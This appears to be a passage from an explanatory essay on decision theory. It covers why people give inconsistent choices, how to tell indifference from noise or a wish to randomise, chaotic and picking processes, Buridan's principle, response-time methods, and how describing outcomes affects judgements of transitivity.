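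Some people also change their answers when the stakes are higher or the choice isn't a gamble. Agranov and Ortoleva asked other subjects a single hard question three times with ten times as much money at stake, and half of them changed their answer. So did 34 per cent on a question about receiving money sooner or later, and 42 per cent on one about dividing money between participants.

### What an even split leaves open

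At least five explanations fit Ana's record of ten apples and ten bananas. She may be indifferent and break the tie differently each time, or have a preferential gap and settle it differently each time. She may have a stable ranking but judge the fruits imprecisely, so that she sometimes takes the one she likes slightly less. Her tastes may change from day to day. Or she may want chance to decide. (A process that follows fixed rules but reacts to tiny details could also give a record that looks random.)

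Recording more of Ana's choices between apples and bananas won't distinguish these explanations, because they all allow an even split. They make different predictions about what Ana will do when the question changes.

| Explanation | A cent on the banana | The same question again at once | A coin flip for a small fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | always takes the banana | may vary | refuses |
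| Preferential gap | may still vary | may vary | has no reason to pay, unless she dislikes deciding |
| Noisy evaluation | varies, with slightly more bananas | varies if she judges the fruits afresh | may pay by mistake |
| Changing tastes | still varies | same answer, unless her tastes change within minutes | refuses |
| Wish to randomise | varies if the wish is worth more than a cent | varies | pays if the fee is small enough |

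Agranov and Ortoleva reject indifference as the explanation for varying answers, because people rarely value two lotteries exactly equally, yet the subjects varied on every hard question. They think the main cause is a wish to randomise. Of the 80 subjects, 49 varied their answers both when the repetitions were far apart and when they were consecutive, but not when one lottery dominated the other. Another 18 varied only when the repetitions were far apart. This fits changing tastes or noisy evaluation, provided that tastes and judgements stay the same between consecutive questions. Only five subjects never varied.

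That "if" matters a great deal. A common model of noisy evaluation, the *drift diffusion model*, describes someone who gathers evidence until she has enough to decide. If X(t) is her running total at time t, then

X(t) = X(t−1) + α[u(p) − u(q)] + ε(t)

where u(p) and u(q) are the utilities of the two options, α sets how quickly the evidence builds up, and ε(t) is random noise. She takes p when the total rises above a threshold and q when it falls below the opposite one. If the utilities are close, the total drifts slowly, so she takes longer and makes more mistakes.

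Agranov and Ortoleva assume that a person who is asked the same question again immediately gathers no new evidence, because she would have collected any evidence worth having before her first answer. But perhaps she can't help reconsidering. If she judges how much she likes each lottery by drawing on memory, and does so again each time, noise alone could change her answer. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test depends on assumptions of this kind. Their subjects answered faster the second and third times, which fits their assumption, but people also speed up once they have read the question.

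### From utility to probability

A *random utility model* lets an observer measure such variation. In this model, the agent always chooses the option with the highest utility, but her utilities vary from one occasion to the next. She chooses x over y when u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0, where u is the stable part of her utility and ε is a random term that can favour either option.

The *logit* version assumes a particular bell-shaped distribution for ε, which gives a simple formula:

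probability of taking x over y = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(x) − u(y)])

Suppose Ana's utilities are 3 for the apple, 2 for the banana and 1 for the pear. The apple is one unit ahead of the banana, so she takes it over the banana 73 per cent of the time. It is two units ahead of the pear, so she takes it over the pear 88 per cent of the time. If two fruits had equal utility, she would take each 50 per cent of the time.

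The sizes of the differences between Ana's utilities now affect how often she chooses each fruit. Utilities of 300, 20 and 1 give the same ranking as 3, 2 and 1, but with a gap of 280 between the apple and the banana, she would practically never take the banana. An observer can measure the differences only relative to the size of her random term. If she cared twice as much about fruit and her random term were also twice as large, she would choose each fruit exactly as often as before.

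The random term in the model could represent a real change in Ana's tastes, in which case she gets what she wants every time, or an error in judging fixed tastes, in which case the 27 per cent of occasions when she takes the banana are mistakes. The formula is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart. Anyone who wants to give Ana what she values needs to know which it is, because a banana is sometimes the right fruit for her if her tastes change, but never if she is choosing it by mistake.

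### The triangle condition

Random utility does rule out some patterns. Ana has some probability of choosing the apple over the banana, another of choosing the banana over the pear, and a third of choosing the pear over the apple. At any moment she has some ranking of the three fruits. A ranking without ties must agree with one or two of these choices, because agreeing with all three or none would make it circular. If her ranking varies but doesn't depend on which pair she is offered, the three probabilities must add up to between 1 and 2. This is called the *triangle condition*. With three fruits, any pairwise probabilities that meet this condition can come from some mixture of rankings.

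| | Apple over banana | Banana over pear | Pear over apple | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First record | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | passes |
| Second record | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | fails |

Ana could have an ordinary ranking every day and still produce the first record, in which she usually takes the apple over the banana, the banana over the pear and the pear over the apple. Suppose her ranking, from best to worst, is apple, banana, pear on a third of days; banana, pear, apple on another third; and pear, apple, banana on the rest. Each of the three comparisons then holds on two days out of three. No mixture of rankings produces the second record. An observer who saw it would have to conclude that something about the pair itself was affecting her choices, perhaps because she compared different fruits on different features.

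However, passing is weak evidence, because Ana would pass easily even if she flipped a coin for every pair. The probabilities would then add up to 1.5.

### Noise or a wish to randomise?

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that some people like to randomise when given an obvious way to do it, but deny that this is usually why people give different answers to the same question. In their view, people evaluate options with some noise, which matters most when the options are almost equally good.

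They begin with the original experiment. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that differences in utility couldn't account for the pattern, because these differences predicted little once the analysis controlled for whether a question was hard or easy. But the average payouts of the two lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones. Agranov and Ortoleva had also designed the hard questions using a pilot in which people answered such questions slowly and split about evenly, as people do when options are close in value. The labels "hard" and "easy" therefore already contained most of the information about utility, so the utility differences could add little.

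For a better test, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs. Thirty of the pairs were new, and most of these fell between the hard and easy pairs in difficulty. Each pair came up four times, never twice in a row. The researchers estimated each student's utility function from 20 other pairs, so the estimates didn't depend on the choices they were meant to explain. Students answered inconsistently on about 50 per cent of the hard pairs, 16 per cent of the new pairs and 1 per cent of the easy ones. Inconsistency increased as the estimated utilities of the two lotteries got closer.

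Preferential gaps alone wouldn't explain this, because a gap can be any width. We would also have to assume that people have more trouble comparing options that are close in value.

In the second half of the experiment, students chose how to mix the same lotteries. For each pair, they picked one of five urns. Each urn held four balls, with zero to four standing for the first lottery and the rest for the second. An urn with two balls for each lottery corresponds to choosing each lottery twice in the earlier rounds. If students had changed their earlier answers to get the mixture they wanted, their urns should have matched those answers. Students picked a mixed urn in 945 cases, and only 15 per cent of these matched.

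An exact match is a demanding standard, because someone who mentally tosses a fair coin before each of four choices will split them evenly only three times in eight. But even if students had randomised separately each time, using the odds of the urn they later picked, about 40 per cent should have matched. The problem is clearest among students who picked an even urn, most of whom hadn't been producing an even mixture before. In 181 of the 337 cases, they had earlier taken the same lottery all four times, which would happen with fair coin tosses only one time in eight.

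A third experiment, with 221 people online, offered a coin flip that was free or cost 10p, 30p or 50p. Participants took the free coin 11.9 per cent of the time and a paid one 4.5 per cent of the time. Without a coin on offer, they gave inconsistent answers to about 32 per cent of the repeated pairs. People who were more inconsistent were hardly more likely to use the coin. Of the 221 participants, 56 (25 per cent) paid for a coin at least once, compared with 29 per cent in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment. Both experiments suggest that a substantial minority will occasionally pay to randomise, but not enough people do so, or often enough, to account for most inconsistency.

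Noise doesn't explain all the results either. One of the repeated pairs was a choice between 98 tokens for certain and 103 for certain. Their utilities are very close, so a model that adds separate noise to each option predicts frequent mistakes, but only four of the 103 students gave inconsistent answers. A model in which people's attitude to risk varies fits this result better, because anyone who likes money would choose 103 however cautious they felt. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) also report that task difficulty doesn't explain the variation in their own repeated lotteries. They link it to conflicts between features that stand out, such as the probabilities of the best and worst results.

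Alós-Ferrer and colleagues kept their repetitions apart, so their experiments also tell us little about how people answer the same question several times in a row. They call Agranov and Ortoleva's result convincing evidence that people want to randomise when the possibility is obvious, but add that announcing the repetitions may have suggested to subjects that they ought to vary their answers. It seems reasonable to treat ordinary inconsistency as a sign that someone finds two options close in value, and to look for a wish to randomise only where she knows about the repetitions or chooses to flip a coin.

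### Machina's mother

Someone can want a coin flip for its own sake. In a 1989 paper, the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has a single treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she strictly prefers flipping a coin to handing it to either child.

Machina's mother prefers flipping a coin to giving the treat to either child outright, though an observer might think she is indifferent and only breaking a tie. Savage's small bonus distinguishes the two. If she were indifferent, adding a cent to the treat if Abigail gets it would be enough to make her choose Abigail, but she would still flip. She might even pay to use the coin, which someone who was only breaking a tie would never do.

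The coin flip also doesn't show that the mother is indifferent between Abigail and Benjamin getting the treat. Another mother might slightly prefer that Abigail get it, perhaps because Benjamin had one yesterday, but still flip a coin because she cares more about giving both an equal chance. To find out how either mother ranks the two outcomes, we would have to make her choose without a coin and see whether adding a small bonus to either outcome decided her choice.

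If we describe each outcome only by who gets the treat, Machina's mother violates an axiom of expected utility theory called *independence*. The axiom implies that if you rank two outcomes equally, replacing one with the other in a lottery leaves the lottery exactly as good. A lottery that gives Benjamin the treat on both heads and tails is the same as giving it to him outright. Replacing Benjamin with Abigail on heads turns that lottery into the coin flip. Since the mother ranks the two outcomes equally, the axiom implies that the coin flip is exactly as good as giving Benjamin the treat, but she strictly prefers the coin flip.

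The calculation is just as simple. If each child's getting the treat has a utility of 10, the expected utility of the flip is ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. If the utilities are 11 and 10, it is 10.5, which is less than she would get by giving the treat to the favoured child. The average of two numbers can never be higher than both, so no utility function defined on who gets the treat can put the coin on top. (Counting fairness as part of the outcome would change this.)

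Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects broke the same axiom when they paid for a coin, assuming they cared only about the money and didn't press the button by mistake. The subjects who varied their answers also tended to break expected utility theory in a standard test devised by the economist Maurice Allais, as we would expect if some of them were hedging. We can model hedging by supposing that a subject scores each lottery on two scales and counts only the lower score. If one lottery scores 10 and 4, and the other 4 and 10, each is worth 4 to her. A coin flip between them scores between 4 and 10 on both scales, so she prefers it to either lottery.

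In Machina's story, the coin favours Abigail. Benjamin argues that his mother should flip again, because she has just said she would rather flip a coin than give Abigail the treat. Machina expects her to reply that Benjamin has had his chance. An observer who arrived after the flip would see her give Abigail the treat when she could have flipped a coin, and might conclude that she would rather give it to Abigail than flip. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to know that she had already flipped the coin.

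### When a coin makes things worse

People who care about risk may have the opposite reason not to be neutral about flipping a coin. Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, asks whether someone who is indifferent between two bets may choose between them by flipping a coin. Under expected utility theory she may, because the flip is worth the same to her as either bet. This is also true for people who are averse to risk only because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last.

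The philosopher Lara Buchak has a different theory of risk aversion, *risk-weighted expected utility*. It starts with the utility of the worst possible result, then adds the gain in utility from each result to the next better one, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In Doody's example the function squares the probability, so a gain with a one-in-four chance is multiplied by one-sixteenth.

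He considers two bets on a horse that has a one-in-four chance of winning. The first pays 4 if the horse wins and 2 if it loses. The second pays 1 if it wins and 3 if it loses. The calculations, with utility equal to money, are:

- First bet: 2 + (1/4)² × 2 = 2.125
- Second bet: 1 + (3/4)² × 2 = 2.125
- Coin flip between them: 1 + (7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)² = 2.03125

The bettor is indifferent between the two bets, yet she would rather take either one outright than let a coin decide. Her refusal of a free coin flip therefore wouldn't show that she preferred one of the bets. The problem arises only when at least one of the options is risky, so under this theory Ana could still toss a coin to choose between the apple and the banana.

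Doody thinks this counts against Buchak's theory. The flip has the same average payout as the bets and the same variance, a standard measure of spread around the average, so it is unclear what extra risk the bettor is avoiding. He also shows that the theory can make her reject a good set of options. Suppose one door leads to a choice of either bet or $2.125 in cash, all of which she values equally, and another door leads to $2.0625. If she expects to pick at random behind the first door, she values that door at only $2 and takes the second, although she prefers every option behind the first to $2.0625.

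She could avoid this by settling on a prize before she opens the door and sticking to her plan. Doody replies with Thoma's argument that people who follow Buchak's theory and choose whole plans this way will end up doing roughly what expected utility theory recommends. Buchak's theory would then give sensible advice about the doors, but would lose most of what made it different from expected utility theory.

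## A choice settled by a tiny detail: chaotic decision processes

A choice can look random even when a fixed rule determines it. A toy agent that chooses between A and B illustrates this. It starts each decision with an internal number x between 0 and 1, which depends on conditions such as the exact temperature of the room. It replaces x with 4x(1 − x) twelve times in a row, then takes A if the final x is above 1/2 and B otherwise.

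If the agent starts at 0.3, the first step gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 and the last step gives about 0.55, so it chooses A. If it starts at 0.3001, the last step gives about 0.15, so it chooses B.

| Steps completed | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.475 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |

A process like this is *chaotic*, meaning it follows fixed rules but small differences at the start grow until they determine the result. Here the differences roughly double with each step, on average, so an observer would have to measure the starting number about twice as precisely for every extra step. The agent's choice switches at each of the 2¹² = 4,096 starting numbers that make the final number exactly 1/2. Near 0.3 these switches are about 0.00035 apart, so starting at 0.3004 leads to A again.

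If the starting numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent takes each option about half the time. An observer who can't measure x sees the same sort of record he would get from an agent that flips an ideal fair coin, one whose result isn't determined by physical laws or anything else. He could tell the two agents apart only by controlling the starting number. If he reset it to 0.3 every time, the toy agent would always take A, while the coin flipper would still take each option about half the time.

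### Does the cause express a value?

The toy agent took A because it started at 0.3, but that doesn't mean it valued A more than B. One way to check whether a choice reflects a preference is to change something unrelated to either option. If Ana prefers apples to bananas, making the room very slightly warmer shouldn't change her choice, but it can change the toy agent's.

This test has exceptions in both directions. An employer who always takes the top file takes it at any temperature, whatever he thinks of the candidates. And if Ana always takes the heavier of two bags of apples, a gram can change her choice, but only when the bags weigh almost the same, whereas the toy agent is sensitive to tiny changes almost everywhere. We also have to decide which changes are irrelevant, and that depends on how we describe the outcomes.

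A second test is to add Savage's small bonus to one option. As built, the toy agent ignores money. If its starting number is 0.3, it takes A even with a thousand dollars attached to B, which an observer could mistake for a very strong preference. If the starting number varies, it takes each option about half the time, whichever one has the bonus. That looks like a preferential gap, except that an agent with such a gap would normally choose the option with the bonus if the bonus were large enough.

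Announcing the bonus might also disturb the process. Suppose reading about an extra cent moves the starting number from 0.3 to 0.3001. If the cent is on B, the agent switches from A to B, as an indifferent person would. But it would also switch to B if the cent were on A, and so miss out on the cent. An observer therefore has to try the bonus on each option, and from many starting numbers.

We could also test whether the agent will work to get what it picked. Suppose it picks A, but someone hands it B and puts A behind a door. A person who values A enough will open the door, and will look for another way in if it's locked. The toy agent does nothing, because its rule contains no further step. This test isn't conclusive either, since a preference may be too weak to justify the effort, and an addict may work hard to get a drug he wishes he didn't want.

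The tests are more useful together. Suppose that opening the door is worth the trouble to anyone who prefers A by a dollar.

| Agent | Slightly warmer room | A cent on B | A behind a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A by a dollar | takes A | takes A | opens the door |
| Indifferent, and uses the chaotic rule to break ties | may switch | takes B | leaves it shut |
| Toy agent | may switch | may take either | leaves it shut |

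Values can still affect choices made by a chaotic process. Suppose we redesign the agent so that adding a dollar to A lowers the cutoff from 1/2 to 1/4. The agent will then take A about two-thirds of the time. Each choice still depends on a detail that nobody tracks, but how often the agent takes A depends on what A offers. We would learn almost nothing about this agent from one choice, but quite a lot from a few hundred.

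### Picking and choosing

In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing* from *picking*, a distinction that fits the second agent in the table. They define choosing as taking an option because of differences in one's preferences, as quoted by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Picking vs. Choosing*. Someone who is picking is indifferent between the options, so she takes one without a reason to take it over another. A shopper who wants a tin of soup may choose tomato over mushroom, but she picks one of the identical tins of tomato.

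*The Concept of Picking* argues that when reasons don't single out an option, the agent has to fall back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. The shopper's hand might go to the nearest tin, or something in her brain might work like the chaotic rule. The process explains why she took this tin, but we can't infer anything from it about what she values beyond wanting tomato soup. The paper distinguishes picking from tossing a coin, acting on a hunch and following a brute desire. It holds that picking, which it doesn't treat as a defect, needs a different kind of justification from choosing. The shopper can justify taking one of the tins without being able to justify taking that particular one.

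Strictly speaking, an agent picks only when its reasons fail to settle the choice. The indifferent agent does this, since it would have taken the better option if there had been one, but the toy agent has no reasons at all.

An observer who knows that someone picked still can't be sure that she was indifferent. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) deals with hard cases, in which good reasons support each option but weighing them against each other doesn't settle the choice. These cases look more like preferential gaps than indifference, and people may settle them by picking too.

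Picking also marks a limit of standard decision theory. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit suggests that the theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. The big decisions she means are personal ones that transform whoever makes them.

### A chooser too erratic for any tastes to fit

The toy agent is sensitive to a detail inside itself, whereas Danan's example agent is infinitely sensitive to a detail of the options. The options are numbers. The agent values a number x at x if x is rational (can be written as a fraction of whole numbers) and at −x if it isn't, and it always takes the number it values more.

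The agent takes 0 over √2, because √2 is irrational and so has a value of about −1.41. But it takes 1.4142 over 0, because 1.4142 is rational. Longer decimal approximations can get as close to √2 as we like, and the agent will take each of them over 0.

These choices fit a ranking perfectly, so the agent would pass any consistency test. But an observer who measures the numbers with any finite precision can't predict the next choice, because every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers. The toy agent is easier to predict, because an observer who could measure x finely enough could map all 4,096 switches.

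Danan's method for recovering tastes from choices also fails here, because no tastes that fit these choices satisfy both continuity and nonsatiation:

1. The agent takes 0 over √2, so it must like 0 at least as much.
2. Since a small change can always improve an option, some number b very close to 0 must be strictly better than √2.
3. Since strict preferences survive small changes, b must also be strictly better than any decimal close enough to √2, and the agent must take b over that decimal.
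4. But b has a value close to 0 and the decimal has a value of about 1.41, so the agent takes the decimal.

Danan's requirement that choices aren't too erratic excludes such agents. An observer can look for violations, but can't confirm the requirement with a finite number of choices, because the next decimal place might always matter.

### Buridan's principle

Some sensitivity to tiny details seems unavoidable in any physical decision maker. In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues for this with the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

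One bale is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the ass starts at some point x from 0 to 1. Its position after a fixed time, say a week, is A(x). If it starts at 0 it stays there, so A(0) = 0, and likewise A(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that physical mechanisms are *continuous*, so that a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in the later position. As x goes from 0 to 1, A(x) must therefore take every value between 0 and 1, so there is a range of starting points from which the ass still hasn't reached either bale after a week. The same argument works for any length of time.

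No device can be certain of making a discrete decision from a continuous input within a fixed time. Buridan's ass can't escape this by following a rule for when it can't decide, such as going left, because it would first have to decide whether it can decide, and that decision has a borderline too. Lamport argues that random vibrations don't guarantee a decision either. They stop us from starving the ass on purpose, but they are as likely to keep it on the borderline as to push it off.

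Computer engineers ran into this problem in practice. A computer regularly checks whether another device has signalled for attention. If zero volts means no and five volts means yes, a check made while the signal is changing may find 2.5 volts, which some circuits read as no and others as yes. Either answer would be fine, since the computer can deal with the device now or a moment later, but the computer can fail if it doesn't settle on one. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that it still hasn't settled falls exponentially with time, so engineers can make failures very rare by having the computer wait a little longer.

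The principle still applies to a physical version of the toy agent, even though the agent always stops after twelve steps, because the physical version would have to compare the final number with 1/2. Suppose it hesitates whenever the number it compares is within 0.001 of 1/2. If it skipped the twelve steps and compared the starting number directly, 0.2 per cent of starting numbers would make it hesitate, all of them in one interval. With the twelve steps, about 0.13 per cent would, spread over 4,096 separate intervals. So chaos spreads the borderline cases across the whole range without making hesitation more common.

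Lamport cautions that no experiment could show that a decision takes unlimited time, because the ass might always decide the day after we stop watching. The principle also depends on continuity, which no measurement of finite precision can confirm. It is still useful as a warning that decisions can occasionally take far longer than usual. A circuit that normally decides within a microsecond can take milliseconds if a tester finds the right input. Lamport adds that two psychological models of decision time also predict that it increases without limit near the borderline, although researchers had ignored that part of the models.

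### What response times add

If people hesitate when options are close in value, an observer can learn something about their preferences from how long they take to choose. This helps when choice frequencies aren't enough. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from the known result that choice frequencies reveal nothing about preferences unless we make assumptions about the noise in a random utility model.

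In their example, a person chooses between a dollar for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of $20. Her attitude to risk varies, and she takes the dollar 60 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that the noise is symmetric will conclude that she prefers the dollar. But when she favours the dollar, its utility is higher by at most 0.83, whereas when she favours the gamble, its utility is higher by as much as 2.31. On average the gamble's utility is higher by 0.05, so by the model's definition she prefers the gamble.

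Response times help because a quick choice suggests a large difference in utility. Let p be the probability that Ana takes the apple over the banana, and let F(t) and G(t) be the shares of her apple choices and banana choices that she makes within time t. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that she likes the apple at least as much if

p · F(t) ≥ (1 − p) · G(t) for every t.

In other words, the number of apples she has taken must never fall below the number of bananas. Here are two records of 100 choices.

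| | Within 1 second | Within 2 seconds | In total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First record: apples | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| First record: bananas | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Second record: apples | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| Second record: bananas | 20 | 30 | 40 |

If the first record shows the same pattern at all other deadlines, it reveals that she prefers the apple. Each deadline corresponds to a size of utility difference, because she decides faster when the difference is larger. So for any given size, differences that large favour the apple more often than the banana, and the average difference must favour the apple too. The second record does not reveal which fruit she prefers, because she takes more apples overall but her quick banana choices suggest that she sometimes likes the banana much more.

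The method can also give no answer when one exists. In the example with the dollar, the fastest choices would all be for the gamble, although she takes the dollar more often overall. The condition fails in both directions, so an observer would avoid the mistake but would not learn that she prefers the gamble.

If we do assume symmetric noise, response times can reveal how someone ranks two options she has never chosen between. Suppose Ana usually takes a pear over an apple, but slowly, and usually takes a pear over a banana quickly. She then prefers the pear to the banana more strongly than she prefers it to the apple, so she prefers the apple to the banana. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that comparing average times isn't reliable, and that the right measure depends on how often she takes the pear. If she takes the pear over another fruit 80 per cent of the time, the right measure is the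 time within which she makes the fastest quarter of those choices, because 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

The main theorem assumes that people choose faster as the difference grows, but we don't need to know how much faster. It also assumes that the noise averages out to zero and that some model of this kind fits the data. The usual random utility models meet the condition whenever one option is better, and so does the drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. An observer who believes one of these models therefore loses nothing by using the more cautious test.

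If we assume the drift diffusion model, we can estimate preferences numerically from choices and response times. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) proposes treating a decision z made in time t as evidence of strength z/t. If we score an apple as 1 and a banana as −1, an apple chosen after half a second counts as 2, and a banana chosen after four seconds counts as −0.25. In an application to choices between earlier and later payments, adding response times improved the predictions and changed the estimates of the subjects' preferences.

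People may stop deciding at their natural speed if they know someone is timing them. In bargaining experiments, Krajbich and co-authors found that buyers took longer to reject an offer when rejecting it meant giving up more. A seller could use the delay to work out how much a buyer would pay, which gives the buyer a reason to say no quickly.

Response times would also mislead an observer about the toy agent. Suppose each of its twelve steps takes slightly more or less time for mechanical reasons. The agent chooses A and B equally often and equally fast, which the theorem would classify as indifference. But the agent isn't comparing A and B, so its speed carries no information about their value. The observer could discover this by adding larger and larger sums to A. An indifferent person would choose A every time, and faster as the sum grew, while the toy agent would keep splitting its choices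 evenly at the same speed.

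## Maurice's holidays: how the description of outcomes decides who is indifferent

A woman can walk home through a park or along a street, and she always goes through the park. Whether she has a preference depends on how we describe the outcomes of the two walks. If the outcome is getting home, both walks have the same outcome, so we can't state a preference between them. If the outcome includes the route, she prefers the park, and strictly so if she still takes it when someone offers her a few cents to use the street. If it also includes the date, she chooses each day between two outcomes she has never faced before and will never face again. Her choice today then can't conflict with her choice yesterday, so we can't test whether she has a stable preference.

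Suppose a second walker flips a coin each evening and takes the park on heads and the street on tails. If we describe her choices only by route, she takes each about half the time and seems to favour neither. If we add the coin's result to the description, she always takes "the park after heads" over "the street after heads", and "the street after tails" over "the park after tails", so she seems to have two firm preferences.

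| What the outcome includes | Walker who always takes the park | Walker who follows the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Getting home | one outcome, so no preference | one outcome, so no preference |
| Route | prefers the park | favours neither route |
| Route and coin result | prefers the park after either result | prefers the park after heads and the street after tails |
| Route and date | no choice ever recurs | no choice ever recurs |

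Savage's small bonus can help us decide whether to include the coin in the description of outcomes. Suppose it lands heads and we offer the second walker a cent to take the street. If she accepts, she was probably using the coin to break a tie, and we can describe her outcomes by route alone. If she refuses, and also refuses a cent to take the park after tails, she seems to care about following the coin, much as Machina's mother cared about giving both children a chance. But this test assumes that the date doesn't matter, because otherwise we couldn't infer anything about the other evenings from her choice on the evening with the bonus.

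Philosophers call this sorting of results into outcomes the *individuation* of outcomes, and they call changing it *reindividuation*. Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that, in Savage's theory, the description of a decision must cover every feature the agent cares about. Someone choosing between an Italian restaurant and an evening at home should include whether the restaurant serves tiramisu, but only if she cares about it. She can do this because she knows what she cares about, but an observer who has only her choices is still trying to find that out.

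### Maurice's three choices

The philosopher John Broome showed how much depends on the way outcomes are described in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. His character Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. These preferences are circular, so they violate *transitivity*, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

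*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) recounts Maurice's explanation of his preferences. He prefers home to Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to the mountains because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. He doesn't mind choosing Rome over the mountains, because he considers that cultured.

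If Maurice cares about cowardice, "staying at home" covers two different outcomes. His full ranking, from best to worst, is:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

Each of his three choices gives him the higher of the two outcomes on offer, and the circle has gone.

A trader could still make money from Maurice. Suppose Maurice is at home and the trader offers him a mountaineering trip for a dollar. Refusing would be cowardly, so he pays. He then pays a dollar to exchange the mountains for Rome, and another to exchange Rome for staying at home. If home is a single outcome, he has paid three dollars for what he already had. If it is two outcomes, he has moved from his lowest-ranked outcome to his highest, paying a dollar for each step. But the trader can offer him the mountains again, which returns him to the lowest-ranked outcome,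 and collect another three dollars. Splitting "home" therefore doesn't protect Maurice's money, and only changes whether we describe him as paying for nothing or paying to avoid feeling like a coward.

### The same excuse for everyone

Filipović's next character, Herb, is investing in car makers and wants only the highest return. He picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. When someone points out that his choices are circular, he says he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences are as transitive as Maurice's.

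This works for any set of circular preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, we can replace A with "A when the alternative is B", which ranks first, and "A when the alternative is C", which ranks last.

We can even excuse every possible pattern of choice by redescribing the outcomes. There are 24 choice functions over an apple, a banana and a pear, and only six of them fit a ranking. Suppose we count an apple taken from {apple, banana} as a different outcome from an apple taken from {apple, pear}, and so on for every fruit and menu. There are three outcomes on the menu of three and two on each of the three menus of two, which makes nine, and none of them appears on more than one menu. Whatever Ana does, we can rank the four outcomes she takes above the five she leaves. All 24 choice functions now fit a ranking, so knowing what she takes from three of the menus doesn't help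 us predict what she will take from the fourth.

Finer descriptions are sometimes useful. Splitting candidate A into "A on top of the pile" and "A underneath" helps us predict what someone who always takes the top file will do next, because the same positions come up again with other candidates. A label that applies to only one menu or one day can't help us predict other choices.

### Rational requirements of indifference

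Broome used Maurice to attack a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. According to *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993), a Humean believes that no single preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on your finger. An extreme Humean thinks no combination of preferences can be irrational either, but a moderate Humean thinks some can. For example, a moderate Humean thinks it's irrational to prefer A to B if you care only about their results and prefer the result of B, or to have preferences that violate consistency requirements such as transitivity.

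Most decision theorists are moderate Humeans in practice, because their axioms restrict how preferences fit together but not what people may want. But if people can distinguish outcomes however they like, Maurice, Herb and everyone else satisfy transitivity. The moderate Humean then has no requirement left to impose on them, so her view becomes extreme Humeanism.

Broome suggests two ways to stop this. The first is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ by a *justifier*, his term for a difference that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to allow any distinction, but to require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ by a justifier.

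Both approaches lead to the same verdicts. Suppose it isn't rational for Maurice to care whether he stayed at home instead of visiting Rome or instead of going mountaineering. If we treat these as one outcome, his preferences are circular again. If we treat them as two and require him to rank them equally, his preferences are inconsistent, because he ranks the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second. But if staying at home really is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, that makes it a worse outcome, and his preferences are rational. Herb has no such defence, because what a share earns doesn't depend on which other share he could have bought.

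A moderate Humean can't accept either remedy, since each implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves. But without one of them, she can't criticise any pattern of *practical* preferences, meaning preferences between things a person might have to choose between. Maurice will never have to choose between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains, so his choices can't show directly whether he ranks them equally. Broome concludes that consistency alone can't define rationality, and that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean" (quoted by Mamou).

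Broome's remedies also give a clear result for the walker who always takes the park. It's hard to see why anyone should prefer the park on 3 May to the park on 4 May, so she must rank them equally, and we can then compare her choices on different days. It's harder to say whether the other walker may care about the coin.

But Broome is asking what it is rational to prefer, while an observer usually wants to know what someone actually prefers. Suppose a superstitious woman walks through the park every day except the 13th of the month, when she takes the street. If her superstition isn't a good reason, Broome's principle treats walking through the park on the 13th as the same outcome as walking through it on any other day, and her choices look inconsistent. Yet an observer who includes the 13th in the description can predict her route perfectly. The finer description is better for finding out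 what she values, even if she would be wiser to value something else.

### Who decides which differences count?

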